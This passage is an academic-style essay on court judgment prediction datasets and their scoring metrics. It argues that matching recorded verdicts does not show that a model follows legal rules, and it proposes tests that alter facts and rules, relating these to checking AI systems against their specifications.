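# Court judgment prediction datasets as a test of whether models follow rules

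## What judgment prediction is and how it is scored

Legal judgment prediction is the task of giving a court's decision from a text or record describing the case. Political scientists first tried it in the 1950s, on a small set of US Supreme Court rulings. Computer scientists have since built collections of up to millions of judgments, and they now use the cases to test the same large language models that people use for writing and programming. The task could test whether a machine can apply written rules, because courts have to decide by them, but a model that gives the same verdict as the court may not have applied the law.

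Rule-following means reaching the answer the rule gives because of the facts the rule makes relevant, and changing the answer when those facts or the rule change. Outcome mimicry means reproducing recorded decisions using any features that correlate with them, whether or not those features are legally relevant. Both can produce the same verdicts on a given set of cases.

### One case through the task

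*CAIL2018* (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) includes a sample entry from its collection of 2,676,075 Chinese criminal cases. The input is the part of the published judgment that sets out the facts, in this case about a defendant named Hu. A pattern-matching script extracts three items from the part that records the decision: the article of the criminal law that the court applied (Article 234), the charge (intentional injury) and the prison term (12 months). These items are the outcome labels, the court's recorded decision, which researchers use as the right answer when they train or score a model.

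A model is trained to predict the labels of about 1.7 million such cases. In testing, it receives the facts of cases it has not seen before and predicts an article, a charge and a term for each, which a program compares with the labels. If the model predicts Article 234, intentional injury and 12 months for Hu, it gets full marks regardless of how it reached those answers.

"Prediction" is a slightly odd word for this task. Medvedeva and McBride (2023) point out in *Legal Judgment Prediction* that machine-learning researchers use it as a synonym for classification, while lawyers use it to mean a forecast of something that has not happened yet. In Hu's case, the court had already decided when it published the account of the facts that the model receives.

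### What the model has to give

In many datasets, the model has to predict only who won. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer, 2021) labels each appeal to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court as an approval or a dismissal. To keep to two labels, it counts partial approvals as approvals and partial dismissals as dismissals, and it excludes appeals that failed on formal grounds. Researchers studying the US Supreme Court usually try to predict whether the justices will affirm or reverse the lower court. For the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights, the basic task is to predict whether there was a violation. A harder task is to predict which of the Convention's 66 articles and protocols the state violated, if any.

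In criminal datasets, the model often has to predict the charge, the applicable statute article and the prison term, as in Hu's case. Some researchers have the model estimate the term in months, while others sort terms into bands. *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (Cui, Shen and colleagues, 2022), which compares 31 datasets in six languages, describes one with five bands, running from exemption from punishment to three years or more. In civil cases, the label is usually whether the judge rejected, partially supported or supported each plea. For a claim for damages, this label would show whether the claim succeeded wholly, partly or not at all, but not the amount awarded. A model could in principle estimate that amount, but none of the survey's five main tasks requires it.

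*From Arraignment to Resolution* (Rosen and Culotta, 2026) treats a criminal case in a US city as a sequence of hearings. A model predicts what will happen at the next hearing rather than the final verdict, and its predictions come from a list of twenty events, such as a bond decision, a guilty plea or a jail sentence.

How much we can learn from a correct answer depends on what the model is asked to predict. A yes-or-no verdict is easy to get right by luck. A statute article names the rule, but it is scored as one more label, and a model can learn to attach "234" to descriptions of fights just as it learns to attach "intentional injury".

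### From hand-coded facts to prompted models

The earliest systems worked from facts that a person had picked out by hand. Kort's *Predicting Supreme Court Decisions Mathematically* (1957) studied cases about the right to a lawyer. Kort identified factual elements that the justices had stressed, such as the defendant's youth or a coerced guilty plea, used a formula to derive a numerical value for each from some of the decisions, and then predicted the rest. According to Cui and colleagues, this early work used 26 elements, with 14 cases to set the values and 14 to test them. *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (Martin, Quinn and colleagues, 2004) used only six features, including the issue area, the type of each party and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative. The researchers built classification trees, which are branching series of simple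 questions, from 628 past cases and used them to forecast the Court's October 2002 term. The trees got 75.0% of 68 outcomes right, while the forecasts of 83 legal experts were right 59.1% of the time. The researchers call the model "essentially nonlegal", and two affirmative action cases from that term illustrate why. All six features were the same in both cases, so the tree for Justice O'Connor forecast a vote to reverse in both. It was right about the undergraduate admissions case but wrong about the law school one, because the features did not include whatever separated the two cases for her. One term is a small sample, as the researchers acknowledge, but it is enough to show that a forecaster can do reasonably well with no access to the law.

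Later systems took the text of the case as input. Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, counted the 2,000 most frequent words and short phrases in 584 judgments, leaving out the sections that announce the result, and trained a classifier on the counts. It was right 79% of the time on average. These counts discard most of the word order, so "the officer struck the applicant" and "the applicant struck the officer" produce similar counts. Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019), in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, fine-tuned BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of English text, by training it further on labelled cases. BERT accepts only 512 word pieces at a time, while the facts of a case in their training set averaged about 2,400 words, so their hierarchical version encodes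 each paragraph of facts separately, then combines the results. On about 11,500 cases from the same court, it achieved a macro-F1 score (explained below) of 82.0, compared with 71.8 for word counts.

Researchers can also give a general large language model the facts and a question, and take its answer without training it on labelled cases. In an early attempt, according to the review of earlier work in *Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026), GPT-3 outperformed baseline models on Chinese criminal cases. *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (Hou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) surveys the refinements since then: prompts that lay the problem out as a legal syllogism (rule, facts, conclusion), retrieval of similar precedents, and simulated courts in which several copies of a model argue the case. Prompting has not resolved the older doubts. *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026)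 tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 from December 2025, on 535 Taiwanese criminal judgments spread evenly over 107 categories of offence. The models were reasonably accurate on the type of verdict but struggled to cite the exact articles of law. A wrong citation does not prove that a model ignored the rule, since people misremember section numbers too. Still, a model can evidently predict the type of verdict correctly without correctly citing the law behind it.

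### Accuracy, precision, recall and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's answer matches the label. Precision and recall are calculated for one outcome at a time. For "approval" in the Swiss data, precision is the share of the appeals the model marked as approved that the court did approve, and recall is the share of the appeals the court approved that the model marked as approved. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low unless both are fairly high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the outcomes, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one.

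The difference matters because some outcomes are more common than others. In the German-language test set of Niklaus and colleagues, the court dismissed four in five appeals. The table shows how a model that always answers "dismissal" would score.

| Court's decision | Cases | Answered correctly | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 1,915 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dismissal | 7,810 | 7,810 | 80.3% | 100% | 89.1% |
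| Both | 9,725 | 7,810 | | | |

The constant answer never marks an appeal as approved, so its precision for "approval" is undefined and by convention counted as zero. Its accuracy is 7,810 ÷ 9,725, or 80.3%. Its macro-F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores, 0 and 89.1, or about 44.5. The best model that Niklaus and colleagues trained on these cases, a hierarchical BERT, scored lower on accuracy (77.1%) but higher on macro-F1 (68.5), so ranking by accuracy alone would put the constant answer ahead of it.

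The ranking of real models can reverse in the same way. Of the 202 charges in the Chinese dataset, the ten most common account for 79.0% of cases. The neural network that Xiao and colleagues tested had the highest accuracy, 97.6%, but its recall averaged over the charges was only 21.4%, so it missed most of the cases for a typical charge. A simpler classifier based on word counts had a lower accuracy, 94.0%, but a higher average recall, 56.2%.

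An accuracy figure means little without the score that a constant answer would have earned. Aletras and colleagues chose equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so a constant answer would have scored 50%, compared with their 79%. In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016) used an expert-coded database to predict case outcomes over two centuries and were right in 70.2% of them. The Court affirmed in 16,718 of the 28,009 cases, so always predicting "affirm" would have scored 59.7%. Aletras and colleagues therefore beat the constant answer by 29 points and Katz and colleagues by about 10, although their accuracy figures differ by only about 9 points.

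Some papers report micro-F1, which pools all the answers before calculating and equals accuracy when every case has exactly one label. Rosen and Culotta, for example, report 0.57 for their next-event model against 0.18 for guesses drawn from event frequencies, but their main scoring method uses the number of events that occurred at each hearing. They note that this inflates the figures, because nobody would know that number in advance.

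Scores from different set-ups are hard to compare. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) reports 88.9% accuracy for Qwen3-8B, a small general model with no legal training, alongside a macro-F1 of 64.0 for a fine-tuned legal BERT on European human rights cases. The paper warns against concluding that Qwen3-8B did better, because it only had to choose between two answers while the legal model had to identify the articles at issue, and because accuracy and macro-F1 measure different things.

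### Shortcuts

A model that always predicts the most common outcome gets a low macro-F1, but a model can still score well by reaching right answers for the wrong reason. It may rely on a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the data but that the task is not meant to test.

*Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) mentions a well-known example from tests of whether one sentence follows from another. The system receives a premise, such as "A man is playing a guitar on stage", and a hypothesis, such as "The man is not awake", and has to decide whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to decide, but in 2018 researchers found that models that never saw the premise could solve a large share of the problems, because the wording of the hypotheses carried traces of the right answer. If the people who write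 the contradictions often use "not", for instance, a model can do well by treating "not" as a sign of contradiction. An ordinary test set does not reveal this shortcut, because the same people wrote it and it contains the same traces. In 2019 other researchers exposed a related shortcut, relying on sentence structure, by building examples in which the structure suggested the wrong answer. Models that had come to depend on it failed on these examples.

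Legal text contains many details that could let a model predict the outcome without applying the law. Chalkidis and colleagues examined which words one of their models weighted most heavily in a case where police officers had beaten a man for several hours. The court had found a breach of Article 3, the ban on torture and inhuman treatment. The highly weighted words included "concussion" and "bruises", which are legally relevant, but also "Kharkiv", the name of a city. Such weights are weak evidence of what drives a model's answer, and the researchers say only that the place names may indicate bias. But a model that had learned that complaints from certain cities usually succeed would also have predicted this outcome correctly.

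### Specifications for AI systems

People who build AI systems face the same uncertainty. A specification is the set of written rules that developers or users lay down for a system's behaviour, such as a developer's general principles for its model or a company's instructions to the assistant on its website. Specification adherence is how closely the system's behaviour conforms to those rules. Developers can check it much as researchers score judgment prediction, by running the system on test cases and comparing what it does with what the rules require. Suppose a bank instructs its assistant to disclose account details only to customers who have passed an identity check. If every impostor in the test conversations is also pushy, an assistant that reacts to pushiness will pass the test but later give the details to a polite impostor. Developers can't test every situation a system will meet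 in use, so it matters whether good behaviour in testing came from the rule or from something that happened to accompany it. It also matters when the rule changes, because if the bank starts to require a second check, an assistant that follows the written rule will ask for it immediately, while one that reacts to tone will carry on as before.

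## Why matching verdicts does not show that a rule was followed

A high score does not show that a model follows legal rules. The argument that it does assumes that courts decide cases by applying legal rules and that the model gives the same verdicts as the courts. Both premises are less certain than they look, and even if they were true, the model could give the same verdicts without applying the rules.

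The premise that courts apply rules is close to what legal philosophers call formalism. In *Legal Formalism and Legal Realism*, Leiter (2010) describes formalist theories as holding that the legitimate legal reasons open to a judge justify exactly one outcome, in all cases or in some range of them. A legal rule resembles an if-then statement, in which a consequence follows if the facts meet certain conditions, but Santosh, Ashley and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* that an exception or a superior rule can defeat a rule that seems to apply, that the wording may be vague, and that judges have some discretion. When a verdict depended on the judge's discretion, a model that gives the same verdict has matched that discretion.

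Whether a model really matches the courts depends on its input, which in most datasets is the facts as the judgment states them. Medvedeva and McBride explain that the parties' accounts change during a case, and that the court considers only the facts that bear on the rules it finds relevant. The court has therefore partly applied the rule before the model receives the facts. Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, compare this to "predicting" whether a judge had cereal for breakfast yesterday from a nutritional analysis of what was on the judge's plate.

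### A benefit with two conditions

Even if the tribunal always applies the rule and the model receives the facts unaltered, matching verdicts does not show that the model applied the rule. Suppose a city pays a housing benefit to people whose income is below a limit (condition A) and who have lived there for at least two years (condition B). Of 1,000 applications, a tribunal grants 500, refuses 480 because the applicant earns too much, and refuses 20 only because the applicant arrived too recently. The table shows how a model that checks only income would perform.

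| Applicant | Cases | Tribunal | Model that checks only A | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets A and B | 500 | Grant | Grant | 500 |
| Lacks A | 480 | Refuse | Refuse | 480 |
| Meets A but lacks B | 20 | Refuse | Grant | 0 |

The model scores 98% with half of the rule missing. Macro-F1, which exposed the constant answer in the Swiss data, does not reveal this gap. F1 is about 98 for both grants and refusals, because the model errs only on a rare kind of refusal and refusals as a whole are common. A small test set may also hide the problem. If a researcher draws 100 new cases from the same mix, there is a 13% chance (0.98 to the power of 100) that none of them is decided by residence alone, in which case the model scores 100%.

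A balanced test set might contain 20 grants and 20 refusals for lacking only B. The income-only model grants all 40 and is right about 20 of them, so it scores 50%, the level of chance. A second model that checks both conditions but errs in 3% of cases of every kind scores about 97% on either set. On the original 1,000 cases, it therefore ranks below the income-only model, even though it is the one that uses the whole rule.

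Learning about residence would raise a model's accuracy by only two points, so training does little to make the model do so. This imbalance is plausible in real data, because people who know that they fail a plain condition may never apply. A collection of past decisions is therefore likely to lack the cases that would show whether a model has learned that condition.

### Three tests of behaviour

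The balanced set exposes the income-only model because someone already knew which condition to check. A more general method is to alter cases and see what happens to the answer. If x is the facts of a case and r is the rule, then L(x, r) is the answer the rule gives on those facts and m(x, r) is the answer the model gives. An ordinary accuracy test keeps r fixed and counts how often m(x, r) equals the outcome label, which is not enough to show that the model follows the rule. In the table, x′ is the altered facts and r′ is the altered rule.

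| Test | What the tester alters | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Label-preserving change | The facts, so that L(x′, r) = L(x, r) | m(x′, r) = m(x, r) |
| Label-changing change | The facts, so that L(x′, r) ≠ L(x, r) | m(x, r) = L(x, r) and m(x′, r) = L(x′, r) |
| Changed rule | The rule, so that L(x, r′) ≠ L(x, r) | m(x, r) = L(x, r) and m(x, r′) = L(x, r′) |

An applicant with a low income who has lived in the city for three years should get the answer "grant". The answer should stay the same if the tester changes the applicant's name or lengthens the stay to five years. It should change to "refuse" if the tester shortens the stay to one year, or keeps the applicant the same but raises the residence requirement to four years.

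No single test is enough to show that a model follows the rule. A model that always answers "grant" passes every label-preserving test, and one that reverses its answer after any edit passes the label-changing tests if its original answer was right. The income-only model answers correctly when an edit changes the name or the income, so only an edit to the length of stay reveals that it ignores that fact.

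The conditions also require the model to give the right answer before the change. If the city abolishes the residence requirement, for example, the income-only model will be right about recent arrivals only because it keeps giving the answers that were wrong under the old rule. A changed-rule test also needs a model that can take a rule as input. A prompted language model can, but the word-count classifier of Aletras and colleagues could not, so a researcher could change its rule only by retraining it on different labels.

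All three tests assume that somebody knows L(x, r), and sometimes nobody does. A park sign that forbids vehicles clearly applies to cars, but lawyers can argue about whether it applies to a baby stroller. *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) discusses a US insurance case that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". One of the judges, Kevin Newsom, suggested that courts might consult language models about the ordinary meaning of such words. Pruss and Allen reply that applying a legal term always involves a value judgment, which evidence about how people use the word cannot settle. If they are right about hard cases, the tests have to use only alterations whose legal outcome competent lawyers agree on, such as changing the length of residence to one year when the rule requires two.

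### Law as prophecy

One could object that the law is whatever the courts will do, so a model that predicts the courts knows the law. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts, came close to this view in *The Path of the Law* (1897), where he defined law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He advised looking at the law as a bad man would, who has no interest in ethics but wants to stay out of jail and keep his money. For the bad man, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make him suffer if he does or fails to do certain things. His duty to keep a contract, for instance, means only that he must pay damages if he breaks it.

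Holmes's bad man needs predictions of what will happen if he acts one way and what will happen if he acts another, and a list of matched verdicts doesn't supply them. Holmes says that a lawyer stating a case leaves out that the client wore a white hat when making a contract, because the lawyer foresees that the courts will act the same way whatever the client wore. This is a claim that changing the hat preserves the label. The income-only model would predict that a poor newcomer will get the benefit, but the tribunal would refuse it. So even someone who fully accepts Holmes's definition of law has reason to alter the facts and check how the model's answer changes.

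### Rules as reasons

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that predictive accounts of law left out what makes something a rule. In "Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules", a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he describes an observer who watches a traffic signal and notes that when the light turns red, the traffic will probably stop. The observer treats the light as a sign of what people will do, as clouds are a sign of rain, while drivers treat it as a reason to stop and as grounds for criticising anyone who doesn't. Hart calls the observer's point of view external and the drivers' internal. An observer who records only regularities can predict behaviour quite well, and can even use the predictions to live among the group without getting into trouble, but the resulting description will contain no rules.

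Hart also makes the simpler objection that we can say without contradiction that a man had an obligation to report for military service, even though he had bribed the court and had no chance of being punished. In a dataset, his case would be labeled "acquitted". A model trained to reproduce labels should give that answer, but one that follows the law should answer "guilty". As long as courts mostly apply the law, both models should usually give the same answer. Where the court went wrong, however, matching the label is evidence against rule-following.

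A later chapter, *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, draws the same distinction with an example about scoring a game. The official scorer's ruling is final, but a drunk or careless scorer may record a run when the batsman never moved. That ruling settles the game's score but doesn't change the scoring rule. Similarly, an outcome label records a court's final ruling, even if the court misapplied the law.

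An observer has to look beyond the act itself to tell whether a person is observing a rule or merely doing what it happens to require. Hart contrasts an adult chess player's move with that of a baby who pushes a piece into the right place. The difference lies in what the player does before and after the move, what the player would do or say in other circumstances, and above all whether the player is disposed to justify the move by the rule if challenged. The player need not be thinking of the rule, since experienced players often move, and drivers often brake, without doing so.

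The three tests collect part of this evidence, because they show what the model does in other cases. The disposition to justify is harder to use as evidence, because a language model has learned from text that includes a great deal of legal justification and can produce a fluent one for a wrong verdict as well as a right one. People can do this too, and Hart concedes that some judges may decide by hunch and pick a suitable rule afterwards. Passing all three tests would show that a model's answers depend on the facts and the rule in the right way, which is the most that judgment prediction could hope to test. It would not show that the model accepts the rule as a reason in Hart's sense.

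### Prediction as behaviourism

Pasquale and Cashwell make a similar complaint about judgment prediction itself. They call it a "jurisprudence of behaviorism", after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, because it treats a judge as a black box that turns inputs into outputs. Forecasters with records of 10,000 past storm clouds over Lake Ontario might predict the path of the next one better than a trained meteorologist without those records, and judgment prediction treats judges like those clouds.

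Their main target is the study by Aletras and colleagues. They ask readers to imagine that the researchers had tracked every detail of the judges' lives, including the size of their shirt buttons, the calories in their breakfasts and the speed of their commutes. With enough measurements, they argue, some cluster of these details might also have raised accuracy from the 50% of a coin toss to the study's 79%, and nobody would have called the result intelligent.

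A feature can be legally irrelevant and still predict verdicts reliably. Aletras and colleagues tested their classifier on cases held out of its training, where correlations that arose by chance would usually disappear. For Article 8, which protects private and family life, the classifier's most predictive group of words included "son", "body", "result" and "russian". Pasquale and Cashwell warn that if the court used such a model to decide which applications to hear first, it might put cases about sons ahead of cases about daughters. That would be a legal mistake even if the word "son" had predicted past outcomes well.

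Pasquale and Cashwell also object that the method ignores meaning. This was plainly true of word counts, but it is much less obvious for a model that can read a rule in its prompt. Their charge of behaviourism also applies to the three tests, which use only inputs and outputs, but the tests add control over the inputs. For example, a predictor that relied on the judge's shirt buttons would fail once the judge changed shirts. The tests still don't give a losing party an explanation of the decision, which is a large part of what Pasquale and Cashwell want from a court.

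### If judges do not follow the rules either

The American legal realists, who wrote mostly in the 1920s and 1930s, would have questioned using judges as the standard for following rules. According to Leiter's *Toward a Naturalized Jurisprudence* (1997), the writers usually counted as realists all held that judges "respond primarily to the stimulus of the facts". Frank, in *Are Judges Human?* (1931), treats rules as one of many influences on a decision. He argues that a judge reaches a hunch about the whole case without neatly separating what happened from what the law requires, and that the hunch then affects how the judge reports the facts, "both to himself and to the public". Holmes had already written that "You can give any conclusion a logical form". He saw behind that form a choice between competing policies, which the judge often made unconsciously.

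A realist could therefore ask why a model should have to follow rules when judges don't. This is a fair question for someone who only wants to forecast a particular court, and who should use whatever influences its judges, as Martin and colleagues did. But it doesn't support the argument from matching verdicts. If courts do not decide by rules, agreement with them is even weaker evidence that a model follows rules. And if Frank is right about reported facts, the account that the model reads already partly reflects the judge's hunch.

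Aletras and colleagues thought their result gave some support to the legal realists, because the sections of the judgments that set out the facts predicted the outcome well. Pasquale and Cashwell answer that a court whose decisions did not depend heavily on the facts would be lawless. A judge who applied rules mechanically would also respond to the facts, since the conditions in the rules are about facts. The sample was also skewed for this purpose, because it left out applications the court had rejected as inadmissible, mostly on procedural grounds. In those cases, the law may have decided the outcome regardless of the facts.

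Hart thinks some sceptics are disappointed absolutists, who find that rules have exceptions nobody can list in advance and conclude that there are no rules. If I promise to visit a friend but stay at home with someone who is dangerously ill, there is still a rule that people should keep their promises. "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule," he writes. A judge who decides by intuition may also be applying a rule, provided the judge was already disposed to observe it. This seems right, but it leaves open how often real judges depart from the law, which researchers have since studied in experiments. If realists turned out to be right about most cases, recorded verdicts would be a poor guide to the rules, but the standard for saying that a model follows a rule would not change.

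### Many rules fit the same answers

Any finite set of answers fits more than one rule, and this problem affects even the three tests. Philosophers usually discuss it through Wittgenstein, but lawyers in countries that rely on precedent also meet it in practice. Hart observes that there is no single correct way to state the rule behind a line of decided cases, although lawyers often agree that a particular statement of it is good enough.

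If a case consists of n yes-or-no facts, there are 2ⁿ possible kinds of case and 2^(2ⁿ) possible rules for granting or refusing. With only income and residence, there are 4 kinds of case and 16 rules. Seeing the model's answer to a new kind of case rules out half of the remaining rules, but another case of a kind already seen rules out none. All 500 grants in the benefit example are the same kind of case. If the 480 refusals include both newcomers and long-standing residents, the 980 cases that the income-only model gets right cover three of the four kinds and leave two possible rules, "A and B" (low income and long residence) and "A alone" (low income). The model's answer to one altered case, with a low income and a short stay, would rule out one of them.

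With ten yes-or-no facts there are 1,024 possible cases, and a tester who tried 1,000 of them would still have 2²⁴ rules, or about 16.8 million, that fit the results. The text of a real judgment contains far more than ten facts, so no set of altered cases will single out one rule. But the tester can choose which rules to exclude, starting with the shortcuts that the data make likely. Many of the remaining rules will be odd, such as one that demands two years' residence except from people born on 29 February. Changing the rule being tested excludes more of them, because a fixed habit that matched the old rule on every tested case would match the new one only by a second coincidence.

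If this difficulty were decisive, we could never say that a person plays chess by the rules either. We accept a few dozen legal moves as good evidence because we know roughly how people learn games and what mistakes they make. We know less about how language models generalise, so we need to test them on more altered cases, chosen to target the cues that predict the label. Researchers who train a network on a rule they wrote themselves can test this most thoroughly, since they can generate any case that would distinguish that rule from a rival.

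## The datasets, criminal and civil, by jurisdiction

A tester who uses real court cases did not write the rules, so they have to find the rule that governed a case before altering anything. A judgment dataset is therefore useful for the three tests only if users can tell which rule governed each case and what its legal elements were, meaning the separate conditions it sets, such as intent or damage. Most of the datasets below name the rule at best and omit its elements.

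### Criminal cases in China

Xiao and colleagues built CAIL2018 from 5,730,302 criminal documents on China Judgments Online, the website where the Supreme People's Court publishes decisions. They kept only judgments with a single defendant and dropped charges and law articles that appeared fewer than 30 times, which left 183 articles and 202 charges. The ten rarest charges make up 0.12% of the cases, or about 3,200 out of 2.7 million.

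They also dropped the first 102 articles of the Criminal Law because these do not relate to specific charges. Those articles contain the general rules of criminal liability, including those on age, mental illness and self-defence. A user can learn from the labels that the court applied Article 234 to Hu, but not that Hu was old enough to be responsible, sane and not acting in self-defence.

This omission hardly affects scores, because Chinese courts convict almost everyone they try. According to Dui Hua, a US-based human rights group that compiles China's official court statistics, the courts acquitted 631 of 1,431,585 defendants in 2022, or 0.044%, and the rate has been below 0.1% since 2010. Caixin's *Why So Few People Are Found Not Guilty in China* (2025) reports that 418 people, or 0.03%, were acquitted or found not criminally liable in 2024, according to the prosecution service, which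 counts only public prosecutions. Caixin's *Why China's Plummeting Acquittal Rates Spook Entrepreneurs* (2026) reports 3,221 acquittals from 2021 to 2025, 41.2% fewer than in the previous five years.

A model that always answered "guilty" would have been correct for 99.96% of defendants in China in 2022, so there is little point in asking a model for the verdict. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Guilt* that existing Chinese datasets contain only guilty verdicts. The task is therefore to choose the charge, assuming the defendant is guilty of something.

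Choosing the charge involves some legal elements. To tell fraud from theft, for example, a model should check whether the victim handed over the property because of a deception. But both crimes also require a defendant who is old enough and sane. Every defendant in CAIL2018 meets those conditions, so a model can ignore them without lowering its score. The housing example, by contrast, included 20 newcomers whose cases would have exposed a model that used only income.

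The few acquittals are also not a random sample of the weak cases. Dui Hua describes an unspoken rule that prosecutors can withdraw an indictment, or work with judges to arrange a lighter punishment, when the evidence is weak. Such a case either never produces a judgment or enters the data as a conviction with a short prison term. A model trained to predict prison terms could then learn to predict shorter ones when the evidence is doubtful, although the law calls for an acquittal.

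### Adding innocent defendants

Zhang and colleagues built LJPIV, short for legal judgment prediction with innocent verdicts, to fill this gap. They start from a three-stage doctrine of German origin that Chinese courts also use. Under it, a judge can find a defendant guilty only after deciding, in order, that the conduct met the elements of the offence, that nothing such as self-defence justified it, and that the defendant was responsible, given their age and mental state.

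LJPIV takes convictions from CAIL2018 and two other Chinese datasets. A language model rewrote half of the cases so that one stage of the test for guilt is not met. In an illegal logging case, the model reduced the felled timber to 3 cubic metres, below the 10 required for the crime. In an assault case, it added facts that turned the blow into self-defence. In others, it made the defendant mentally ill or below the age of criminal responsibility. The dataset has 1,120 training cases and 1,140 test cases. Half of the defendants are innocent, three in five of them because an element of the offence is missing. Sentence-level labels show which parts of the text bear on which stage.

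Over five rounds, five legal annotators checked samples of the rewritten cases against the law and corrected the faulty ones. One category still looks doubtful. LJPIV treats deaf, mute or blind defendants as innocent, but Article 19 of the Criminal Law only lets courts reduce or waive punishment for deaf-mute or blind offenders.

DISC-LawLLM, a Chinese legal model from 2023, was right about 61.07% of the guilty defendants in the CAIL2018 part of the test and none of the innocent ones. It may not have learned any of the conditions that could excuse a defendant, or it may never have treated "innocent" as a possible answer, since its developers had trained it only on convictions. Qwen2-7B, a small general model, got 87.0% right on the same part after the researchers trained it on LJPIV to answer the three questions separately. Its accuracy fell to 68.0% and 56.3% on cases from the other two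 sources. Always answering "innocent" would score 50% on any of these test sets, so 56.3%, from only 80 cases, is barely an improvement.

These scores date from 2024 and come from models far weaker than current ones. The dataset's design is also a problem, whichever model is tested, because a language model rewrote every innocent case and none of the guilty ones. A model trained on LJPIV could therefore do well by recognising the rewriting.

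### Newer Chinese data

Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Multi-Agent Empowered Legal Judgment Prediction*, collected 150,000 criminal judgments from 2014 to early 2024 because they considered CAIL2018 out of date. Their dataset, JurisMM, labels article, charge and prison term, as CAIL2018 does. They excluded cases under articles that changed between 2014 and 2025 and balanced the categories, which left 101,544 cases.

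The first of these steps helps a user who wants to know the rule, because an article number identifies a rule only as long as the article's text stays the same, as it did for every case in JurisMM. But it also means a user cannot compare decisions from before and after an amendment, which would have been a natural source of tests of whether models follow a rule after it changes.

The second step makes the task much harder, because a model can no longer do well by getting a few common charges right. In 2018, the neural network of Xiao and colleagues predicted 97.6% of charges correctly, a score now mainly of historical interest. A network of the same general type scored 69.6% on JurisMM, although the two datasets also differ in other ways. When Kang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o directly, it named the right charge in 43.6% of cases and the right article in 38.0%. They then had GPT-4o play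 six roles in a simulated court, with a searchable library of statutes, charge definitions and precedents. This raised the figures to 88.2% and 87.2%, but GPT-4o still predicted the right band for the prison term in only 40.9% of cases.

Without the library, the simulated court's accuracy on articles fell from 87.2% to 65.3%. The library held both statutes and 46,365 decided cases from JurisMM itself, so the system may have been reading the rules or copying the article from a similar case. Removing only the statutes would help to separate the two explanations.

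JurisMM also includes 83 cases with material from video, such as images of crime scenes and evidence. Adding the images raised the simulated court's accuracy on charges from 51.8% to 55.4%, a difference of three cases.

A second dataset from 2026, *AR-BENCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues), contains far more of the law. It has 8,700 criminal judgments annotated with 20 kinds of information, including the court's reasoning, the factors that affected the sentence and the full text of the articles cited. The task is to review judgments rather than predict them. The researchers introduced errors into some of the judgments, and a model has to detect, classify and correct them. In one type of error, the prison term is outside the legal limits. In another, the fine is outside the range that the law sets as a multiple of the money involved, for example one to five times.

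For errors like these, a user can work out the right answer from the article and the facts without relying on the court. Of the 14 large language models tested, Kimi-K2-Thinking was the most accurate at detecting errors (92.3%) and Qwen3-Max at correcting them (74.1%). GPT-5.1 scored 86.4% on detection but only 50.9% on correction. The unaltered judgments serve as the standard, so a model that flagged a court's own mistake would be marked wrong.

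### The European Court of Human Rights

The rule in a human rights case is an article of the European Convention, but not every dataset shows which article was at issue. Aletras and colleagues sorted their 584 cases by article: 250 on Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment), 80 on Article 6 (fair trial) and 254 on Article 8 (private and family life). The rule is therefore known even where the court found no violation.

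The larger dataset of Chalkidis and colleagues contains 11,478 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Those from 1959 to 2013 are for training and development, and those from 2014 to 2018 are for testing. Half of the earlier cases are violations, compared with 66% of the test cases, which is roughly the share in the court's database. The label lists the articles that the state violated. If there was no violation, the list is empty and does not show which right the applicant had invoked. Many articles are also too rare for a model to learn from examples. Of the 66 possible labels, 45 never occur in the training cases and another 11 occur in fewer than 50. No model achieved an F1 above 10.6 on those 11, while the best F1 on the more frequent labels was 60.8.

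Later versions restored the missing information. *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) includes rationales, the paragraphs of a case that support the outcome, and lists the articles that the applicant claimed the state had violated. *LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021), a collection of seven English-language legal datasets, turned these roughly 11,000 cases into two tasks. It reduced the labels to ten articles that depend on the facts, and used cases from 2001 to 2016 for training and cases from 2017 to 2019 for testing. The model predicts the articles violated in Task A and the articles allegedly violated in Task B.

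If a prisoner complains of ill-treatment (Article 3) and unlawful detention (Article 5), and the court upholds only the second complaint, the Task A label is Article 5 and the Task B labels are Articles 3 and 5. Someone with both sets of labels can infer that the court considered Article 3 and found no violation.

*Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) gives the model the alleged articles along with the facts. Without them, a model can do fairly well in Task A by recognising the topic, since a case about detention probably involves Article 5. When the model is given Article 5, it has to predict whether the state breached it. The court also knows which articles the applicant has alleged were breached.

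Scores on Strasbourg cases have not risen steadily. *The Judge Variable* (2025) lists F1 scores of 69.3 and 71.2 from two 2024 studies, well below the hierarchical BERT's 82.0 from 2019. The tasks and selections of cases changed, so this does not mean that the models got worse. The 2026 result for Qwen3-8B is more current but not directly comparable with these earlier scores.

### Damages without a formula

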